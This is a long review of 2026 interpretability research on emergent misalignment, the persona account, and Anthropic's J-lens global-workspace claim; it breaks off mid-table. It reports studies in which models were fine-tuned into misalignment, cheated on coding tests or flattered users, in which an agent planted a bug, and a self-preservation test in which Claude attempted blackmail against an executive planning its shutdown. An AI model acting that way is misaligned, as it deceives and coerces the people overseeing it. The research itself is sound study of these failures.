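The toxic persona feature contributes to misalignment, but it is only part of the mechanism. In the OpenAI paper, steering with this feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which steering with a sarcasm feature could increase. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the effect of any single feature. A follow-up from OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features become less active after the bad training and that turning some of them back up makes the model behave well again. Turning many of those features down in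 the original model did little to misalign it.

### Which results came first

Marks and colleagues already knew all the findings listed above when they published their account on 23 February 2026, so its match with those findings is a post hoc fit. But the underlying idea is older. In June 2025, OpenAI suggested asking what sort of person would excel at a training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

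One reader of the post objected that the persona account could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. If the model had stayed friendly after training on such code, supporters could have said it had correctly inferred that the programmer was careless.

An example with invented numbers supports the objection. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the Assistant has a 98% chance of being competent and honest, a 1.9% chance of being careless, and a 0.1% chance of being malicious. These characters write insecure code 1%, 20% and 90% of the time, respectively. After five insecure examples, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to 99%. But if the careless character also writes insecure code 90% of the time, the Assistant is 95% likely to be careless and only 5% likely to be malicious. Nobody has measured these rates,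 so a supporter of the persona account could choose them to fit either result.

One of the authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. In about a sixth of them, for instance, the code gives everyone full access to a file for no apparent reason. The author also pointed out that misaligned answers only have to become more common than before, not common overall. The reader conceded that the bird names would be harder to explain away. These are good answers, but the author gave them after seeing the results, so the reader was right to suggest looking for surprising predictions.

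The post may have predicted one result in advance. It recommends adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training text. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in pretraining led to better-behaved assistants. An author says they finished their first draft before that experiment appeared, but the draft is private, so readers can't check this.

Other tests came later. The table shows when each result appeared, and whether people would expect that result even without the persona account, simply because training on one thing tends to affect similar things.

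| Result | First reported | Expected without personas? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad training in one area spreads to others | February 2025 | Partly |
| The spread mostly stops if the code has an innocent purpose | February 2025 | Less clearly |
| A feature for bad characters drives misalignment | June 2025 | Partly |
| A little good training repairs the model | June 2025 | Yes |
| Narrow safety training makes a model safer in general | June 2026 | Yes |
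| Narrow safety training also brings a particular ethical outlook | June 2026 | Partly |
| Blocking a "persona" part of the activations prevents misalignment | July 2026 | Partly |
| Training spreads further when the prompt is close to the default | October 2026 | Yes |

### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If bad examples suggest a bad character, good examples should suggest a good one. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, using Mistral 7B, a small open model that they had first trained to be helpful but not safe. They wrote four sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories that emphasise duties, consequences and virtues, and the fourth made the AI subordinate to humans. For each set, they trained one model on 500 replies to requests involving harassment and another on 500 replies to requests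 involving illegal acts, along with 500 ordinary helpful replies.

All the models became significantly safer overall, including on types of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. But polite refusals to help with harassment and with a weapon look very similar, so this isn't strong evidence for the persona account.

The second, more specific result is that the models also took on the expected ethical outlook. For example, the model trained on replies based on consequences agreed more with statements about consequences than with statements about duties. The persona account would predict that models learn a whole outlook from replies about harassment. But the principles also shaped the wording of the training replies, so the models may have picked up some of the moral vocabulary directly.

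The four sets of principles didn't spread equally well. Del Pinal and his co-authors suggest that an ethical outlook spreads poorly if pretraining hasn't given the model a clear enough character to go with it. Testing this would require measuring how clearly a model represents each outlook before fine-tuning.

### Two tests inside the model

Nadaf looked for the relevant part of the activations before any misalignment training. Nadaf ran identical replies through Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. The differences from four unrelated subject areas overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

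Nadaf then removed this small set of directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is better evidence than a feature chosen after the harmful fine-tuning. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been nothing bad to spread. It's also unsurprising that adding a "recklessness" direction makes a model reckless. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had already been through assistant training, so the experiment doesn't show that they came from pretraining.

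In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) refined the persona account by suggesting that every role a model plays draws on one default persona. If so, training a model in a role close to the default should also affect its other roles, while training it in a very different role should not. They fine-tuned 120 models on behaviours such as flattery, cheating on coding tests and mentioning goblins, each time under one of 15 prompts. The further the model's activations under a prompt were from the default, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

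The researchers also trained the model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, before teaching it sycophancy under that prompt. Sycophancy was then only 5.6 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others, compared with 26 points without the first step. Making the playful persona more like a persona other than the default had a smaller effect, leaving gaps of 11 to 14 points.

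That is a real prediction with a good control. But Zhao and colleagues measured a "persona" by averaging the model's activations over 10,000 pieces of web text after a prompt. This could simply measure how similar the prompts are, and anyone would expect training to spread between similar prompts.

A more direct test had mixed results. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* trained a model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes something false. If the model acts as it predicts Qwen3 would, it should behave as though the false claim were true. It did so to a moderate extent when the belief was harmless, but much less when acting on it would hurt the user. Putting the information in the prompt instead had no effect.

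### Similarity as a rival explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation. They measured how similar each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. (They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer, which makes the correlation look stronger, but it was clear across many layers.)

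They then told four ordinary models to be evil. This time the correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across the models. They concluded that emergent misalignment isn't a general switch to an evil persona. That's right, but Marks and colleagues never claimed it was; they describe a range of possible Assistants whose behaviour also depends on the context. This defence is fair, though it makes the persona account harder to test.

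The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, it caused much less misalignment, although the content was the same. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents related to the bad persona features didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs based on them did. The persona account can explain the second result, since only the question-and-answer pairs show the Assistant itself behaving badly. The first result is harder to explain this way, because bad advice seems to reveal the same character in either format.

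The result hardest to reconcile with a single mechanism comes from Olmo, an open model. The directions for misalignment caused by medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. At least in this model, two cases of emergent misalignment that produce similar behavior don't depend on the same direction.

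### Persona collapse, and why the comparison group matters

Another possibility is that the model gets worse at playing characters in general. In their ICML paper *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four models to answer a moral values questionnaire while playing 100 different people. They compared three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code.

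The models gave more extreme answers after they were trained on insecure code. GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question several times as the same person, with Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency falling by 75% on average.

Consistency also fell by 60% in the models trained on secure code, so most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general. The difference between harmful and harmless training is only about 15 points. Extreme answers also became more common in the secure-code version of GPT-4o, which gave them 48% of the time.

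When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low, but the misaligned models still rated both high. The misalignment therefore doesn't look like a simple switch to a toxic character. Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and persona selection could happen together, and that the toxic persona feature could be a sign of either.

A small 2026 experiment shows even more clearly why the comparison group matters. Researchers recorded the activations of several models playing between 48 and 200 roles, before and after narrow fine-tuning. In the misaligned models, the activations for nearly all the roles had shifted in the same direction. Without a comparison group, this shift would look like evidence that the training had corrupted every persona at once.

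But the researchers also included two fine-tuned models that weren't misaligned, one that still behaved well and one that had become incoherent. Both showed the same kind of shift, so it can't be what distinguishes a misaligned model from a well-behaved one. Without those two models, the shift would have looked like the mechanism of emergent misalignment. They serve the same purpose as a null control, except that they really were fine-tuned and lack only the misalignment.

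The researchers found that, within each family of models, misalignment was more common when the Assistant had moved further than the other roles. This fits the persona account well, but most families had too few models for a reliable test. Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but not in Llama, and in Qwen it may just have undone some of the fine-tuning.

The evidence on collapse also conflicts. In a large Qwen model, Costa and Vicente found that the activations for different personas varied along fewer dimensions after harmful training, mainly in the last layers. In the experiment with the shared shift, they varied along more dimensions in every fine-tuned model, including the two that weren't misaligned. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found that the arrangement of personality traits inside models barely changed. These studies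 used different models and measured different things, so it's too early to say whether collapse is common.

### What would count against the persona account

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of a post by Marks and colleagues, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but doesn't present the persona account as complete. It says that later training might also give a model goals that don't belong to any persona, and that as this training grows, models may become less like the characters they learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues add that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find too much evidence for the persona account.

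They also report an experiment that they think several views can explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose between a maths problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's text instead of replying as the Assistant. It made the coin land on the maths problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the model it was built from usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Perhaps the Assistant's preferences had carried over to other characters, or perhaps the model had preferences of its own.

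The persona account's flexibility is a weakness. Its supporters suggest that a model is simulating a person badly when it outputs that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, a mistake few people would make. That's reasonable for arithmetic, but they could give the same explanation for any behaviour that doesn't fit a character, including everything Costa and Vicente found. They need to say in advance what would count as bad simulation.

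To test the persona account fairly, researchers could ask people who don't know the results to read samples from many training sets and rate how malicious the author of the replies seems. The researchers would publish the ratings before fine-tuning several large models on those sets. If the ratings didn't help predict misalignment after accounting for how similar the training data were to the test questions, that would be strong evidence against the persona account.

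*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) already provides suitable examples. Training on one selected 5% of the bad data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% led to only 20%. If the first selection seemed no more malicious than the second, the difference would be hard to explain with the persona account.

The persona account predicts that training on insecure code should do more harm than training on the same code presented as teaching material, and Betley's group found this in GPT-4o. Nadaf's results with a smaller model ended up going the other way. The first step of training did favour misaligned answers slightly more for the insecure code, but by the end, models trained on it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. These rates are low and come from one model, so they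 don't refute the account. If the same thing happened in large models that often give misaligned answers, the account would lose some of its best evidence.

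## The claim that language models have a global workspace

In July 2026, Anthropic published a claim that is much more specific than the persona account about what happens inside a model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that Claude models keep a small set of internal patterns that they can report, reason with and bring up on request, while most of their processing happens outside that set. They also suggest that several earlier findings each described part of this same structure.

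Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses. One is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, one is by Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness, and one is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

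The name comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. People become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these systems at once. The workspace holds very little, so contents compete for entry. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neural version, in which entry is sudden. About a quarter of a second after a faint stimulus appears, the activity it caused either dies away or spreads across much of the brain. They call this spread ignition. Gurnee and colleagues use the theory as a guide to how information might be organised in a model, and take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

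### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the team looked for patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. If researchers nudge the activations at one layer slightly in some direction, the effect passes through the remaining layers and changes the score of every word the model might say. When the nudge is small enough, the change is "first-order", meaning that it is proportional to the nudge and can be described by a single slope.

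A slope measured on one prompt may reflect something peculiar to that prompt. If the same nudge changes the score for "spider" by +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2 in three prompts, the average is +0.2. The team averaged over 1,000 prompts, and over all positions in each:

$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list in the last layer at the same position or a later one. A table of such slopes is a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Multiplying the table by the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. To read a layer, researchers list the words whose directions match its activations best.

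The J-space consists of all the activations that are sums of positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the sums could produce almost any activation, because the vocabulary is larger than the number of entries in an activation. The J-space part of the activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variation.

The lists of words make little sense in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next word. The team therefore places the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. They admit that their choice of where it ends was "somewhat post-hoc", because they made it after examining the lens's output.

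### Five properties, one of them built in

Gurnee and colleagues took five properties from research on conscious access:

- **Report:** the model can say what is in the J-space when asked.
- **Modulation:** instructions to think about something change what is there.
- **Internal reasoning:** unspoken steps towards an answer pass through it.
- **Flexible use:** many different computations can use the same content.
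- **Selectivity:** routine processing doesn't depend on it.

The team built the lens to find patterns with the first property, then tested those patterns for the other four. This makes the claim considerably stronger than if they had searched for a direction that fit five known results, because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee that unspoken reasoning will use the directions it finds. Building and testing weren't entirely separate, since the team compared versions of the lens partly by how well each recovered unspoken steps. But the versions performed similarly, so this probably made little difference.

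Even the first property needed a test, because directions outside the J-space might support report just as well. The team represented each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations after prompts like "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They split each representation into a J-space part and a remainder, and gave both parts the same strength. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variation. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and used one of the two parts to replace its choice with a different one. The J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the researchers held the J-space fixed, the effect of the remainder disappeared.

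The evidence for modulation is mixed. In the best-known example, Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-space. But in two of the three kinds of task, concepts appeared there almost as often when they were merely mentioned as when the model was told to concentrate on them. The better evidence for modulation is that concepts appeared much less often when the model was told they were irrelevant than when they were merely mentioned.

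### Swapping spiders for ants and France for China

The test of internal reasoning used prompts like "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers measured the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and exchanged them. If $c_s$ and $c_a$ are the two amounts and $v_s$ and $v_a$ the two directions, the new activations are

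$$h'=h+(c_s-c_a)(v_a-v_s).$$

Claude then answered 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

To test whether the spider direction simply contains some of the direction for "8", the team also swapped the answers directly at different depths. Swapping the animals started to work about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. In a separate set of 90 prompts, the team represented the hidden step without using the lens. Swapping the J-space part of this representation changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. With the J-space held fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer only 6% of the time. These results are good evidence that the J-space contributes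 to two-step reasoning about facts.

To test flexible use, the researchers made the same swap, from France to China, in prompts about different facts. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the model's answer for the capital changed from Paris to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. This could happen even if each type of question relied on its own copy of the country. The J-lens averages over many contexts, so its France direction could be a blend of several copies, and swapping the blend would change them all. The summary argues instead that, with separate copies, the swap could have changed at most one answer. To rule out separate copies, researchers would have to try to change the capital without changing the language, and fail.

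France is also one of the best cases. The full experiment made 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and number words, and 76 worked, including 42 of the 48 for countries and none of the 48 for number words. Doubling the swap strength raised the total to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

The team offers two explanations for the number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may handle them inside the workspace in a form the lens can't read. The first explanation limits what the workspace does. The second preserves the claim despite a failed test, so it needs evidence of its own.

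Some evidence suggests that numbers can enter the J-space. While Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, and replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 therefore depended on which step's result it replaced, as expected if later steps use the values in the J-space. But swapping the 4 or the 17 did almost nothing, so the first addition seems to take place elsewhere.

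### What Claude can do without the J-space

In the main test of selectivity, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude then said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

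The researchers made this swap only in the words of the question, so Claude could have picked up the language of its continuation directly from the passage. Another experiment avoids this weakness because the researchers made the swap at every position. Claude read text with lines of a fixed width and either continued it or said how long a line was. When the researchers changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties, the stated length changed from 46 to 65, but Claude still broke its own lines in the right place. Counts hardly appeared in the J-space unless the question required them.

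These are still one-way dissociations, in which a swap changes report but leaves routine writing intact. One mechanism could produce this pattern if report were easier to disturb. A different experiment comes closer to a double dissociation. Telling Claude to imagine that some JavaScript was Python put "python" in the J-space but barely affected a separate probe for real Python code. A sentence in the past tense strongly affected a probe for tense, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. The J-space and the model's other representation of the same property can therefore each change without the other. Researchers could intervene on the representation outside the J-space and see whether Claude's continuation changes while its reports stay the same.

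The team also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude could still classify whether a text was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

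These results could partly reflect how hard the tasks were, since damage of any kind tends to hurt performance on hard tasks first. Removing the J-space hurt Claude's performance on school maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The account predicts this, because a model that writes down intermediate results needs to hold less internally. But writing out the steps also makes each one easier, so difficulty could also explain the difference.

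It's also unclear what "routine" means. After the removal, the model still performed well on factual multiple-choice questions but not on open trivia questions, although both mainly require recall. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on it. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space could never be false. To test selectivity, researchers would have to classify tasks as routine or not before running the experiment, perhaps by how often similar tasks appear in the training data.

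### Whether earlier findings were glimpses of the same structure

In their discussion of related work, Gurnee and colleagues write that several earlier findings "can be read as partial observations of the structure we describe". The wording is cautious, but it makes their account a unifying claim about other people's results. Some of those results are linked to the structure much more strongly than others.

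The closest match is a study by Li and others, who used an older method called the logit lens. This method applies the model's final step directly to a middle layer, as though every layer represented words in the same way. They found the unspoken middle step of two-step questions and changed the model's answer by intervening on it. This is nearly the same result as the spider swap, so it's reasonable to say both studies found the same thing. But the methods are also closely related, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were very different.

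Wendler and others found that models processing other languages pass through representations close to English words. Similarly, when Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, "big" appeared in the J-space, and swapping it for "long" changed the Chinese answer to match. This supports a link between Wendler and others' finding and the J-space, but a model could use English as a common format without having a workspace. Nanda also worries that English words may rank highly only because their directions are stronger, and expects Chinese models to use a mixture of languages.

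Several findings are linked to the J-space mostly by location. Urbina-Rodríguez and others measured how parts of a network combine information and found a distinctive core in the middle layers, which they too connected with global workspace theory. Other measures, such as how varied the activations are at each layer, give a similar range. But more than 90% of the variation in those layers lies outside the J-space, so a structure found there could easily be something else.

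Work on "function vectors", which represent a task such as giving the opposite of a word, found that a few attention heads carry these vectors between positions. Gurnee and colleagues found heads at similar depths that carry J-space content. Anyone with access to the model could check whether they are the same heads. A study of models that process images found a small group of heads that controls which part of a picture the model attends to and what it reports looking at. Gurnee and colleagues call the connection between those heads and the ones they found speculative, which seems right.

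Janiak and others found that if you gradually change a model's input, the activations in its middle layers stay nearly constant and then jump. This resembles ignition, but they studied activations in general, not the J-space.

Finally, Bogdan and Lindsey, who also worked on the workspace paper, found that models store facts about a person in one format while the text is discussing that person and in another after the text moves on. The models could use only the first format to answer direct questions. This fits the workspace account well, and a simple test would be to check whether the first format lies inside the J-space and the second outside it.

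The researchers tested two other earlier findings directly, rather than only noting a resemblance. They repeated an experiment on whether models can report a concept injected into their activations, and another on how models keep track of line length. In each case, they intervened on the J-space and measured the effect on the original behaviour. The findings in the related-work passage need the same test. For example, if function vectors still worked normally after the J-space was removed, that finding would not belong on the list.

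### A prediction about training

If Claude reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something in one situation should change how it reasons there, even when nobody asks it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with what they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks, had Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it partway through.
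2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model principles from Anthropic's constitution, its published statement of how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied them to the task.
4. They deleted the principles from the examples and trained the model to produce only the reflection.

Neither test asked the model to reflect. In one, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself, and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. In the other, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden order to mislead people. A language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers then removed the J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

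| Test | Version | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the planted bug | Original model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reporting the planted bug | After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order to mislead | Original model | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden order to mislead | After reflection training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the planted bug, the removal eliminated most of the improvement, reducing the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03. On the hidden order, the removal also made the original model worse, so the right comparison is between the two models after removal. The gap between them fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement remained.

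Unlike most of the evidence in the previous section, this was a prediction that led to a new experiment. But Nanda thought that various theories of how language models work could have motivated the method, so its success isn't much evidence for this one. The persona account is an obvious candidate, since a model that learns to write thoughtful reflections on honesty has received 10,000 pieces of evidence that the Assistant is honest. The paper also cites earlier work showing that training on written reasoning can change a model's behaviour when it no longer writes the reasoning out.

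Researchers could separate the two accounts by changing where the reflections appear. They could train one model on reflections attached to coding tasks and another on the same principles in unrelated conversations. The workspace account predicts that the first model would improve more on coding tasks, while a simple version of the persona account predicts roughly equal improvement. Ordinary similarity between training and test would also favour the first model, so the researchers would need to check whether removing the J-space directions eliminated the difference. They should also remove an equal number of unrelated directions to check whether the loss of honesty comes from general damage to the model.

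### The ignition test

Dehaene and Naccache saw an early draft and objected that it hadn't demonstrated ignition. They proposed gradually raising the strength of a stimulus shown to a model, such as the contrast of an image. If ignition occurs, the J-space should switch on abruptly, while earlier layers should respond in proportion to that strength. At the threshold, the content should appear fully in some runs and not at all in others.

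Anthropic's team responded with a related experiment. They took sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of two countries, made by mixing the numbers that represent the countries' names. As the blend changed, the activations shifted smoothly in early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the network they switched abruptly from representing one country to representing the other. With an even blend, the J-space part of the activations usually represented one country by the middle of the network, while the rest often did so only in later layers.

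The depth of the jump is useful evidence because the main measurement didn't use the J-lens, yet the jump appeared at the layer where the workspace starts. But the jump also happened outside the J-space, so middle layers may produce one for any ambiguous input. A good control would blend two inputs that matter only for routine processing. The experiment also tested which of two countries won, whereas Dehaene and Naccache had asked whether a weak stimulus would enter the workspace at all.

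The team also estimated capacity, at first putting it at about 25 active directions at once, whereas people can usually hold three or four items in mind. Further tests showed that many of those directions belonged to a single theme. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. These results make the comparison with people more plausible, but the team could have described 25, six or one as "limited capacity". The measurement would have been a stricter test of the theory if someone had first used the theory to predict the number.

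The evidence for competition is also partial. When Claude had to think about two concepts while copying a sentence, both often appeared at the same word, at about the rate expected by chance. A concept and a calculation appeared together only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The result of the calculation reached the top of the J-space in 95% of trials, but in only 72% when Claude also had to hold a concept. Calculations therefore seem to compete for space, but simple concepts mostly don't. Dehaene and Naccache regard the new results as signs of limited capacity, and say it's still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

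### Repeating the work on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used an advance draft of the paper to repeat parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They built their lens from only 25 prompts, but the original paper's tests suggest that this is enough.

| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model had thought of | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success |
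| A distinct band of middle layers | Present, but less clean and split into overlapping bands |
| Unspoken steps in other languages | Succeeded |
| Misspelled words | Succeeded |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step questions about facts | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the hidden step |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

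Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He says the poetry and arithmetic results may have failed to replicate because his team made mistakes or because it used a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but for now those results have no support outside Claude.

The result for two-step questions matters more, because the case for internal reasoning in Claude rests centrally on evidence that the hidden step comes before the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the direction for Paris is roughly the direction for France plus one for "capital city", a model can add those two directions to get Paris without first working out the country and then looking up its capital. Harder questions, whose intermediate and final answers aren't related in this simple way, would show whether this is right.

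The group also reported its own preliminary finding that Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's J-space after ambiguous sentences. When the researchers steered the model away from these phrases, it more often missed a pun or failed to continue a rhyme. They chose the prompts because the phrases were prominent in them, and say they haven't ruled out other explanations.

### A shared memory, a single stream or a workspace

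Nanda is convinced of the scientific claim that models have an internal space for storing intermediate results. He gives no strong opinion on whether this space is analogous to a global workspace, which he treats as a separate, philosophical claim. He grants that the workspace idea seemed to lead to useful predictions, but warns that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis".

He expects such a space because of what a model has to compute, not because of how the brain works. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere. When it reads the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves many facts before it's clear which ones it will need. Many later computations might use "basketball", so it's efficient to represent it the same way each time, just as parts of a program often share a data format. Since the model sometimes has to output "basketball", that shared format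 may well end up close to the one for output. If this is right, we should expect the results of the spider and France experiments from any capable language model, so they don't favour global workspace theory over the simpler idea of a shared memory.

Nanda accepts the paper's claim that the J-lens finds this space better than the logit lens does, and is partly persuaded that the J-lens is useful in practice. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Words like "fake" appeared in its J-space, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed words related to testing from the J-space, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda thinks there is probably some real effect, but the removal may also have stopped Claude from writing that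 the situation was a test, which could itself have changed what it did next. The lens therefore seems better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to proving why a model acted. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that monitoring the J-space can't guarantee safety, because well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it.

Butlin and colleagues further divide the scientific claim into three versions. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they think the paper strongly supports this. A stronger version is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters and what effects it has. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest adds the specialised modules of global workspace theory and a broadcast that reaches all of them, but the paper itself says it has no evidence of clearly separate modules.

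The stream is the crucial part for a unifying claim. Butlin and his colleagues point out that the representations might have little in common except that the J-lens can find them. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with writing, each through its own mechanism. Even their wide influence could result from how they were selected, since a method that looks for directions with large effects on later words will tend to find influential ones.

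An experiment on attention heads comes closest to testing for a shared mechanism. Researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that were best at copying J-space content from one position to another. Claude's rate of reporting injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%, while its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions. Switching off random heads didn't reduce the reports. Switching off the copying heads also reduced experiential language, such as descriptions of what a moment feels like, but only about a third as much as removing the J-space itself did. The same heads therefore matter for at least two behaviours, though much more for one than the other. Repeating the test on two-step questions, planned rhymes and mental arithmetic would show whether these also depend on those heads.

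## Published standards for mechanistic claims and the objections to them

Interpretability has no agreed standards of evidence, so Anthropic's researchers had to decide for themselves which tests a claim about a workspace should pass. Several groups proposed standards in 2025 and 2026. Most designed theirs for claims about one mechanism and one behaviour, so the proposals need adapting for a claim that covers six behaviours.

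### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association, for example that the deference direction is more active when the chatbot defers. The middle rung is intervention, for example that removing the direction makes deferring rarer on average. The top rung is what would have happened in a particular case, for example whether the chatbot would have kept its answer in this conversation if the direction had been weaker. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

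Evidence can be on the right rung and still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. By this standard, the deference team should say which rival explanations its experiments could not distinguish.

The pilot study of wording found that 53.5% of claims could be read as too strong, or 47% if common phrases like "the circuit" don't count against a paper. The share was higher in papers about finding circuits than in papers about practical applications. A language model did the main coding, and when seven models classified the same claims by strength, their classifications agreed only moderately.

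*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* asks researchers to state whether their claim is causal, name the method meant to identify the cause, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. The proposal follows the example of economics, where researchers still disagree about causes but state their assumptions so that others can challenge them. None of ten well-known interpretability papers had a section for these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. A larger audit found no such section in 30 papers, but its coders saw only abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed any section in the main text.

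The deference team would have to list the assumption that removing its direction removes nothing else the six behaviours need. A blown fuse violates this assumption, because it stops both a radio and a toaster by cutting the power they need.

### From a component to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose a principle about measurement and five more about the steps from an observation to a mechanism. This is roughly what they would require of the deference team:

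| Principle | What the team would have to do |
|---|---|
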